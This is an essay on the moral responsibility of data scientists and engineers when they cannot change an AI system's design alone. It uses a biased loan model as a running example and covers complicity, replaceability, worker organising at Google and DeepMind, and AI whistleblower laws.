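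Ruster identifies four barriers from the literature: the belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act, the division of work into modules, and organisational culture. Together, these barriers span all four zones, whereas technical tools work only in the parameter and process zones. A fairness library can help the data scientist measure and reduce the gap, but it can't give her power over the launch or access to a supplier's model, or change what her manager's boss rewards.

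Wang and Blok (2025) similarly warn, in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, that attention to individual AI products can distract from deeper structural problems. They propose analysing both levels together.

Ruster's map organises the literature but does not measure what works, and its categories are debatable. Ruster classes checklists, audits and impact assessments as technical, but a checklist's zone can depend on how a company uses it. A checklist that an engineer downloads for her own use affects her process, but if the bank requires a satisfactory answer before release, it has changed its rules, which puts the checklist in the pathway zone. Ruster also classes education as an intervention in the purpose zone, so a toolkit that includes a good workshop may reach further than the map suggests, at least for the people who attend.

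Changes in the purpose zone have the most potential to transform a system, but they are also the hardest to make, and a retired applicant can't wait for the bank to rethink why it lends. She needs a small repair in the parameter zone, where the data scientist has the skills and the tools work best. But the data scientist needs permission to make that repair before launch, and that permission comes from the pathway zone, where someone else sets the rules.

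## What individuals owe when they cannot change a design alone, and whose values should decide

If the data scientist at the bank reports the age gap and the head of lending launches the model anyway, it will turn away retired people who would have repaid. She didn't have the authority to prevent this, but philosophers disagree about whether that clears her of blame. If she did have the power to change the model, though, someone could fairly ask why her values should decide who gets a loan.

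### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he rejected the usual solutions of blaming the person at the top or the whole organisation. He preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted willingly.

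Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends her analysis to machine learning. One group may frame the task and choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it after release. Many teams also start from a model that another company has trained, which itself had many contributors.

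Take again the case in which the bank buys its loan model from outside, this time with four people contributing to the result.

| Person | What they did | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Recorded zero months in the current job for anyone without an employer | Warned customers what a zero can mean |
| Modeller | Trained the model on that field | Compared refusal rates by age |
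| Modeller's manager | Approved the release because overall accuracy was good | Asked for the comparison, or delayed the release |
| Client, the head of lending | Bought the model and relied on the seller's tests | Asked for the comparison before buying |

If all four acted reasonably on what they knew, this is a many-hands problem in the strict sense used in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the term means a situation in which we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its individual members.

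Such gaps may be rarer than they look. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests two ways to find more individual responsibility. One is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Nobody in the table caused retired people's difficulty in borrowing, but the manager did approve a lending model that no one had tested by age. The other is to accept ignorance as an excuse less often. Some faults are so common that a competent official should expect them, and unequal results for different groups of applicants are among the best-known faults of credit models.

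Raising a concern can change who is answerable for a design even when it doesn't change the design. Suppose the modeller does compare the refusal rates, finds the gap and tells her manager in writing. If the manager releases the model anyway, retired applicants are no better off, but the manager can no longer claim not to have known about the gap.

The modeller has also lost her own excuse. That could give people an incentive not to look for problems, since someone who never splits the results by age never has to decide what to do about them. Thompson's stricter standard partly removes this incentive, because it also blames people for failing to look where a competent person would have.

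Some blame may remain even after everyone has taken their share. The model might wrongly refuse thousands of people, while the client's only failing was not asking a question. Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. He also observes that the people who know about a defect may not be those with the power to fix it. He proposes appointing named overseers to watch for defects in how an organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. As he admits, this adds to the number of people involved, but if the same failure happens again, at least one person will have had a clear duty to prevent it.

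AI coding assistants now contribute to software too, but they can't be held responsible for it. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Jan Gogoll, who studied ethics in software development at the German research institute bidt, thinks developers who use these assistants have more responsibility than before, because the assistants write code quickly without understanding its social context. But he says ethical development shouldn't be "the heroic feat of individuals", and that organisations have to provide time, resources and incentives for it.

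### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

Suppose the modeller's manager tells her to finish the model as it is. She could refuse, but the company would probably give the work to a colleague.

Someone who judges actions only by their consequences will ask what difference her refusal would make. The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended this approach in 1975. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes, he held that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people often mistake a small difference for none.

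In Glover's best-known example, 100 villagers each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. If 100 bandits each stole a plate, each bandit would have taken someone's lunch. Instead, every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of any one bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose component adds slightly to a harm can't count her share as zero.

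This doesn't settle the modeller's case, because a colleague would take the same beans if she didn't. MacAskill (2013) argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that the difference a person makes in a job is the gap between what she would do and what her replacement would do. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would save nine, the doctor's choice of job saves one extra life a week.

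The same idea applies to harm. Let *h* be the harm if the modeller stays, *r* the harm if someone replaces her, and *q* the chance that the company finds a replacement. If the project stops without her, her refusal reduces the expected harm by

*h* − *q* × *r*

Suppose that a model would wrongly reject 1,000 people a year whoever builds it, and that if a practitioner refuses to build it, there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will take her place. If she refuses, the expected number of wrongful rejections is 900 a year, 100 fewer than if she builds it. But if she could stay and reduce the number to 800, refusing would lead to 100 more wrongful rejections a year on average than staying.

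The answer depends heavily on *q* and on how much she could achieve from the inside. She has a reason to misjudge both in her own favor, because believing that she is easy to replace, or that she is a good influence, lets her keep her salary. Some people are easy to replace, like the contractor who walked away and saw the company hire someone else, but a specialist in a small firm may not be.

A refusal can also have effects beyond one job. It may make the next person more willing to refuse, which Glover would call a spiral, or it may bring the number of refusals high enough to stop a project. Shelly Kagan (2011) examined how consequentialists should treat acts that seem to make no difference, and part of the answer is to count the chance that an act will complete such a threshold. Suppose a project will collapse if three engineers leave. If one engineer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance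 that exactly two others will go, then by her estimate her own departure has a one-in-ten chance of ending the project.

MacAskill writes about people who take well-paid but controversial jobs, such as petrochemical engineering, so that they can give the money away. He excludes "reprehensible" careers such as child trafficking, and he accepts that people may burn out or absorb their colleagues' values. He also considers an objection from Bernard Williams, who imagined a man called George deciding whether to take a job making chemical weapons. George deeply opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who would work on them with much more enthusiasm. Williams thought George's commitments gave him a strong reason to turn the job down. MacAskill grants this, but replies that many people have no such commitment, or have one that rests on a mistake about which choice would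 do more good.

### Taking part in a harm

Williams's argument is about George's integrity. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued instead that George would share responsibility for what the factory does. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. No single airman made a noticeable difference, so if people are responsible only for the difference they make, none of the airmen was responsible for the city's destruction.

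Kutz's alternative is the Complicity Principle. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes its opening: "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate". On this view a person is accountable for the harm a group does together, regardless of the difference she makes herself. Kutz applies the principle to an engineer whose company sells his control modules for use in making land mines as well as in consumer goods. He has reason to believe this and may dislike it, but he is complicit because he keeps working with the company. Kutz also describes Miriam, a pacifist who develops technology with likely military uses in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. Her defence, "I only work in the lab", fails because the work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

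Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between what they do and how they describe it. She asks instead whether a person's account of their role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution they work for. The modeller could coherently say that she builds fair credit models if her company usually corrects such gaps and has made one bad decision, but not if it routinely ignores them.

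The modeller doesn't intend to harm retired people, so it is not obvious that she intentionally takes part in a wrong. Brian Lawson (2013) would widen the principle to cover people who knowingly participate, which would include her once she has seen the refusal rates. The legal philosopher John Gardner, who debated the subject with Kutz, insisted that complicity needs a causal contribution. The modeller meets that requirement if she trains the model, because she then helps to cause its refusals. This is true even though a colleague would have trained it in her place, since a person can cause a harm that would have happened anyway.

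A causal test does help with people further away. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's scheme, which separates people who contribute to a wrong from those who only tolerate it or associate with the wrongdoer. An engineer on another team who hears about the age gap and ignores it may deserve criticism, but she isn't complicit in the refusals.

The complicity view explains why someone might feel tainted by work that would have gone ahead without her. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because it doesn't show how much taint is worth accepting to reduce a harm. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler took part in the German war effort, but hardly anyone thinks he should have refused. Complicity is better understood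 as a serious reason to leave than as an absolute bar to staying. The modeller can justify staying if she has a realistic chance of improving the model, but the justification weakens with each year without improvement.

### What she still owes

Philosophers often summarise one limit on duty as "ought implies can", a principle associated with Immanuel Kant. If the modeller cannot stop the release, she has no duty to stop it. This is a good answer to anyone who blames junior staff for every harmful product they worked on.

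People say "I can't" when they mean that something would require a sacrifice. An engineer who would lose her visa by refusing can still refuse, and her defence is that morality doesn't demand so large a sacrifice for so small a chance of success. That defence weakens as the harm grows, so it would excuse going along with a misleading sale banner but not staying silent about software that could kill patients. Some people also bring their inability on themselves. A modeller who puts off an awkward comparison until the day before launch can't escape blame by saying it is too late to retrain.

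She no longer has a duty to stop the release, but she still has the duties she can fulfil. She will usually owe at least a short written objection, since its drawbacks are mostly social. She can also keep a record. Thompson criticises the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it. A useful note on the loan model would give the two refusal rates, the name of the person who saw them and the reason for the decision. The next modeller could then reopen the question without rediscovering the problem.

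The principle also applies differently to groups. No single modeller can stop the release, but ten of them together might, so each may have a duty to find out whether the others would act. This is a duty to try to organise, so a modeller can fulfil it even if the attempt fails.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea for structural injustice, in which many people follow accepted rules and together leave others badly off. Her usual example was clothing made in sweatshops. Young (2005) argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that duties of justice arise from people's connections through social processes, and not only from living under the same government. She contrasts this "social connection model" with a liability model, which is used to identify culprits. In her model, responsibility is shared and mainly forward-looking, and people can discharge it only through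 collective action.

The loan market fits Young's description quite well. Lenders favour steady jobs as a matter of accepted practice, and their combined decisions make it harder for people without employers to borrow. Fixing one model would help at only one bank. On her account, the modeller should work with others in credit scoring, because together they could change what the industry treats as normal.

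No one connected to an injustice can do everything about it, so Young suggests deciding who should do what by considering each person's power, privilege, interest in change and collective ability, meaning access to a group that can already act together. The modeller has little power over lending policy, but she has a good salary and may belong to a professional society. Retired applicants have the strongest interest in change. Young thought that the victims of an injustice share responsibility for ending it, which sounds harsh but also treats them as people with a say.

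Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, objects that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A journalist who has a large audience but no part in unfair lending may be better placed to act on it than a clerk at the bank. The objection seems right about who should act first, but people who take part still have a reason to act that the journalist lacks.

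Young preferred not to blame people for structural injustice, because blame makes them defensive. Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, that if someone has a responsibility to act and does nothing for ten years, it is odd to say that she has done nothing wrong. Otherwise the modeller could keep putting off organising her colleagues without being at fault.

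### Whose values should decide

So far the modeller has been right about the age gap, but a practitioner can also be wrong, or right only by the standards of people like herself. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) report that AI developers' values and ideological orientations "diverge significantly" from those of the wider public. They draw on existing studies and their own new data, but warn that research on developers is limited and often contradictory.

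A 2022 survey by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues compared 175 AI practitioners with a representative sample of 743 Americans and with 755 people who do paid tasks online. On average, practitioners rated values such as fairness, privacy and safety as less important than the representative sample did, and they ranked them differently. The risk that developers would care too little about these values was therefore at least as great at that time as the risk that they would force them on an indifferent public. Liberal respondents were more likely than others to put fairness first, but respondents who had experienced discrimination were not. A practitioner who argues for fairness may therefore be expressing her politics more than the priorities of the people she wants to protect. The survey is too old to show what developers think now.

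The Silicon Valley developers Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed were about 78 per cent male, with a median age of around 30. About 52 per cent described themselves as left-leaning and 14 per cent as right-leaning. A group like this could easily miss what matters to a retired applicant. Good intentions don't fix the problem either. Of those who worked on products meant to support democracy, such as online voting and fact-checking tools, 68 per cent said they had seen their product unintentionally undermine democratic ideals.

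The same objection applies at least as strongly to executives. In the same survey, 81 per cent of developers said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Left-leaning and right-leaning developers largely agreed. These are employees' impressions, and some may blame the boss for decisions that customers or investors forced on the company. But if product teams already build one person's values into a design, excluding engineers' values doesn't make it neutral.

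Executives can reply that they are accountable and engineers aren't, since a board can dismiss a chief executive and regulators can fine the company. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a "forum" that can question and judge them. To test the executives' reply, we can therefore ask whom each person answers to. The head of lending answers to the bank's senior managers and, through them, to shareholders. The data scientist answers to her manager. Neither has to explain anything to a retired applicant unless a regulator, a court or an elected body makes them. Executives have a better claim than engineers to decide how the bank spends its money, but they have no special claim to decide what counts as fair treatment of people outside it.

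How much an engineer's values should worry us also depends on how she uses her power. When the data scientist reports the gap, she informs the head of lending, who still makes the decision. If she secretly adjusted the model to approve more retired applicants, she would be making lending policy herself, and a colleague with different values could do the same to favour someone else. The power to pause a release falls in between. It lets an engineer make others look at a problem without choosing the solution, though the delay still harms borrowers waiting for loans.

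The legitimacy objection is therefore a weak argument against helping practitioners notice problems and speak up, but a much stronger one against leaving contested choices to whichever engineer notices them. Two people can agree that the six-point gap exists and disagree about how much accuracy the bank should give up to close it, and an engineer has no expertise that settles the question.

### Sensitivity for its own sake

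Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, judges people by their character as well as by what they achieve, so it gives a reason to value ethical sensitivity even when that sensitivity doesn't change a product. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the philosopher Iris Murdoch imagined a woman who considers her daughter-in-law common and noisy but always treats her politely. The woman suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see the younger woman as fresh and spontaneous. Her behavior doesn't change, but Murdoch thought she had still done something morally important, because seeing another person justly is an achievement in itself.

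On this view, a data scientist who thinks about the retired people affected by a 15 per cent error rate is better than one who thinks only about the rate, even if the head of lending overrules them both. She may also be more ready to act when she moves to a job with more authority. This is a good argument for teaching ethical sensitivity, but it would do little to justify a toolkit that promises better products or to comfort someone who can't get a loan.

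Critics known as situationists doubt that character governs conduct as much as this tradition assumes. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects on behaviour. In one, which John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973, 40 theology students each walked to another building to give a short talk. On the way they passed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 per cent of those running late. Some students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. They didn't help significantly more often than the others, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

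The experiment doesn't show that character is irrelevant, though the parallel between its hurried subjects and a team facing a launch date is uncomfortable. The correlation between hurry and helping was about 0.4, only slightly higher than the one between moral reasoning and moral behaviour. Neither circumstances nor character explains most of the variation. Defenders of virtue ethics add that Aristotle never thought virtue was common, and that one encounter in a doorway reveals little about a person's habits.

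Darley and Batson also suggested that some of the hurried students hadn't taken in that the man needed help. If so, a deadline can weaken moral perception as well as the courage to act on it. A data scientist who did well in an ethics workshop might still miss the age gap in the last week before a launch. Van de Poel and colleagues treat responsibility partly as a virtue that requires care, moral imagination and practical wisdom, but they also ask what kind of institution would encourage it. Practical wisdom includes knowing when one's judgement is likely to fail. A data scientist who knows that she stops looking for problems under pressure can schedule the comparison by age for the first week of the project.

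## What gives a practitioner's concern more force

The head of lending may refuse one data scientist but give way when ten people ask, when a regulator takes an interest, or when the bank's own rules block a launch until somebody has dealt with the problem. Colleagues who act together can make refusing more damaging for the decision-maker. People who go outside the company bring in regulators, journalists or customers, who can impose losses of their own. A decision right, such as the rule that blocks the launch, changes who has to agree or what happens if nobody acts.

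### Ten colleagues and one manager

Suppose ten people at the bank each have a 10 per cent chance of getting the employment input replaced. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The attempts would not be independent, because all ten people would be asking the head of lending. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she is willing to accept a three-week delay, and nothing they say affects this, their chance stays at 10 per cent however many of them ask. Independent attempts would require something like ten different managers, any of whom could approve the change.

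Most offices are probably somewhere in between. Suppose her mind is equally likely to be closed or open, and that if it is open, each colleague has a 20 per cent chance of persuading her. One colleague then has a 10 per cent chance of persuading her, and ten have about a 45 per cent chance between them.

Refusing can also become riskier for her as more colleagues object. In the earlier example, she put the cost of the delay at 8 and the risk from keeping the employment input at 3, so she refused. Suppose every colleague who signs a letter adds 0.6 to that risk, because any of them might resign or talk to a journalist. With eight signatures the risk is 7.8 and she still refuses, but a ninth raises it to 8.4 and she agrees. A petition can therefore look useless until just before it works, and its organisers can't tell how many signatures they need. Only one of the 27 toolkits that Wong and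 colleagues studied, Design Ethically, offered any help with this kind of organising.

### Project Maven

The best-known success was at Google, which was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Nearly a dozen people resigned. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the 18-month contract when it ended in March 2019, The Intercept (2018) reported. That month Google also published AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

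Google could give in to the protesters fairly easily, because it only had to let one contract expire. Press reports also helped the protesters by revealing the contract in March and putting the company under growing pressure.

The victory was real, but part of it did not last. Even in June 2018, Google had not promised to refuse other military AI work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the company removed the weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

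### How workers claim a say

Maven is one of many such disputes. For *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024), Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected news reports of more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020 and examined the 25 that involved AI. Ten of those were protests against particular contracts.

The researchers divide the handling of a harm into three steps. Somebody identifies the harm, management usually decides what to do about it, and people then respond to that decision. Workers tend to organise when they disagree with management at one of these steps and other ways of influencing management have failed.

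People who object to a technology give different reasons why they should have a say in it. Delivery riders in China went on strike over apps that sent them the wrong way down one-way streets, because the routes put them in danger. Microsoft employees who opposed a military cloud contract argued that they should have some control over how others used their work. In 1986, a group that included 14 AT&T employees wrote to President Reagan that the software for his planned missile defence system would contain too many errors for anyone to rely on it. The group based its claim on knowledge of how such systems fail, and the data scientist at the bank could do the same.

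A campaign may also win something other than what it asked for. In 2020, Microsoft employees called on the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the demand, but soon afterwards barred police from using its facial recognition software. Public pressure over police violence was intense at the time, so it is hard to say how much the employees contributed.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan observe that individuals often bear the consequences of collective action. Amazon fired two employees who had publicly criticised its environmental record and its handling of Covid-19. This is a serious objection to recommending collective action as safer than speaking up alone. A letter with a thousand signatures may protect the average signatory, but it gives less protection to the people who write it and collect the signatures.

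The archive can't show how often campaigns succeed. It includes only campaigns covered in the news, mostly in English, so it would miss a case where a group of colleagues quietly persuaded a manager to delay a launch.

### Military AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid campaigned for the company to end its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed several of them over their protests. In August, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and credited the newspaper's reporting. This gave the campaigners part of what they wanted, but the decisive evidence came from journalists.

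Google's agreement with the Pentagon led employees to sign an open letter in 2026. Close to 600 had signed when news of the deal leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, and went ahead with the deal.

Google had more to lose by agreeing with its employees than it did in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI off the military's networks. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court, but other companies could see that they might be treated the same way if they refused.

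Google's staff also seemed to have less leverage over the company. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' position. She said that after 2018 the company had shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Both opposed the deal, but their accounts are consistent with the smaller number of signatures.

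OpenAI's employees seem to have got further. They objected to their company's own Pentagon deal, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The customers may have mattered as much as the staff, since a boycott costs the company money immediately.

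The public has some sympathy for limits on military AI. In a poll of 1,976 American adults for the think tank ITIF, 53 per cent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). But the poll asked about companies, and someone who wants Google to set limits may not want its engineers to set them.

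### A union at DeepMind

In May 2026, employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tried to turn protest into a permanent right to negotiate by asking Google to recognise two unions. They wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Google declined but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation body, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

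On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, for a ballot covering about 1,000 staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a union official said managers had treated earlier meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. At the start of December, employees expected to vote soon.

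Organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), managers say employees can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The managers have a point, because when a British union wins recognition through the legal process, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays but can refuse to bargain over anything else. Even a clear win in the ballot might therefore leave the military contracts outside the negotiations. It would still give staff a legally recognised organisation, which a petition doesn't.

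British law has recently made it easier for unions to recruit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces, Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices.

In another current petition, more than 500 Google workers make a much smaller demand. They want schools that turn off AI features to be able to keep using the company's search engine (Young, 2026, *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*, 25 November). If scope matters as much as the cases collected by Widder and colleagues suggest, this petition should have a better chance than the one against the Pentagon deal, even though it has about half as many signatures.

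### Withholding labour when AI writes code

Strikes and resignations put pressure on an employer only if the work suffers. AI agents can write and test code with little supervision, which could make it easier to replace an engineer who refuses to do the work. If the chance of replacing her rises from 50 to 90 per cent, her refusal prevents only a tenth of the expected harm instead of half.

People close to these disputes disagree about how far this has happened. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that automation was reducing staff numbers and making internal resistance harder. But Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October 2026, told Steinhorn that models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, so their makers "cannot afford strikes". DeepMind employees also said that the company can't easily replace its researchers and has had no layoffs in years.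 Nobody has yet tested this leverage with a strike, and Steinhorn's publisher is sympathetic to organisers.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 448 Microsoft developers about their use of AI, gives indirect evidence about what gives engineers' objections force. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight, but they were least willing to hand over design work, work with other people, and tasks central to their professional identity. If companies divide work the same way, engineers may now have more power by refusing to design or approve something than by refusing to write code.

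But the survey measured what developers would accept, which may differ from what a company could manage without them. During a strike, a manager might ask the remaining staff to approve more of the agents' work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure was one factor in how closely people checked what their agents did. A strike might therefore lower a product's quality before it delayed the release. That would still harm the company, but it could also harm the people the strikers wanted to protect.

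Worry about jobs may also compete with worry about ethics. In July, more than 4,500 people signed a petition asking Google's managers for better job security, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). That is over four times as many as had signed the letter about the Pentagon by early May. People who fear losing their jobs may be less willing to refuse work, though a group that organised over layoffs could later use the same networks in an ethical dispute.

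### Who whistleblower law protects

An employee who reports a problem to a regulator brings in someone who may be able to punish the company. Whistleblower law makes speaking up less dangerous for her. In the earlier example, an employee rated the benefit of a fix at 10 and the harm of losing her job at 12, so she would stay silent even if she were sure to succeed. If legal protection reduced that harm to 4, she would speak up whenever her chance of success was above 40 per cent.

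The table compares California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, with EU law and the main proposal in the US Congress.

| | SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees; a version attached to a defence bill adds contractors |
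| For disclosing what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate | The company's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | People inside the company or the government |
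| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Proposed; still awaiting a vote in August 2026 |

SB 53 is narrow. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes nearly every employer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a dangerous flaw would have to rely on other laws, and most American states protect only reports of lawbreaking.

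SB 53 requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report a concern internally. The company must tell the person who raised it every month how its investigation is going. This is close to a recorded answer, though the company can still decide to do nothing.

The EU directive covers far more people. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel for reports, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months. Employees can also go straight to a public authority. If nobody takes appropriate action in time, or there is an imminent danger to the public, they can go to the press. Once an employee shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment.

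But an employee can report a breach only if she reasonably believes that the company has broken a rule, and many of the AI Act's rules don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group, which includes credit-scoring models, and to August 2028 for the other (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). If the data scientist worked in Paris, she could not yet report the loan model for failing to meet those duties, although other laws might help her.

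In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect warnings about serious dangers even when no law has been broken, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who support the bill in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. SB 53's future is uncertain too, because a separate Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

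None of these laws fits the loan model well. The bank is not a frontier developer, and the age gap is probably not a danger to public safety. A 2010 American law does protect bank employees who report suspected breaches of consumer finance law, but the change to Regulation B has made it harder to argue that an unintended gap is a breach.

### What going outside has achieved

Legal protection helps employees only if they can prove why they were punished. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will decide for themselves why it happened.

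Publicity has sometimes worked faster than the law. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage.

Liguori's case was similar. When Google announced its classified Pentagon contract, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October and disclosed a clause in her contract that banned her from criticising DeepMind for life. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, says Google told the BBC that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force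 a reversal on gagging former staff.

Kokotajlo and Liguori both won more freedom for people to speak, but Liguori's disclosure has not ended the military contracts she objected to. Google had less to lose by dropping an embarrassing clause than by giving up the Pentagon as a customer. Liguori's main objection was to contracts that may be legal, so even a strong law on reporting breaches might not have protected her.

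### Changing what happens by default

At the bank, the loan model launches unless somebody stops it. A checklist question such as "Have you considered bias?" doesn't change that default, because the team can consider bias and launch anyway. A decision right can reverse the default, so that the model launches only if somebody approves it.

| Rule at the bank | What happens if nobody acts | How the head of lending can still get her launch |
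|---|---|---|
| A reminder to think about fairness | The model launches | She does nothing |
| A named manager must answer every concern in writing before launch | The launch waits | The manager writes "no" and gives a reason |
| A reviewer outside the team must sign off | The launch waits | She persuades the reviewer or has the requirement removed |
| The gap in refusal rates must be under three percentage points | The launch waits | She fixes the model, gets an exception or has the limit raised |

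The autonomy scale that Choudhuri and colleagues use for AI tools makes the same distinction. At one level, the AI's work takes effect only after a developer approves it, while at the next it takes effect unless the developer steps in. A busy or timid developer who does nothing will block the work at the first of these levels and allow it at the second.

A written answer is the weakest of the bank's three binding rules, but it suits problems that nobody predicted. A manager has to read the concern, and the next person who raises it has a record to refer to. A sign-off is stronger because someone else must agree. That person also needs protection from the managers she delays. In Wong's study, for example, a company took away its accessibility team's power to block releases.

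Raising a concern takes the least courage when there is a release threshold. The data scientist doesn't have to argue that six points is too many, because the bank agreed on a limit of three before anyone knew how this model would perform. To release it anyway, the head of lending has to have the awkward conversation and ask for an exception.

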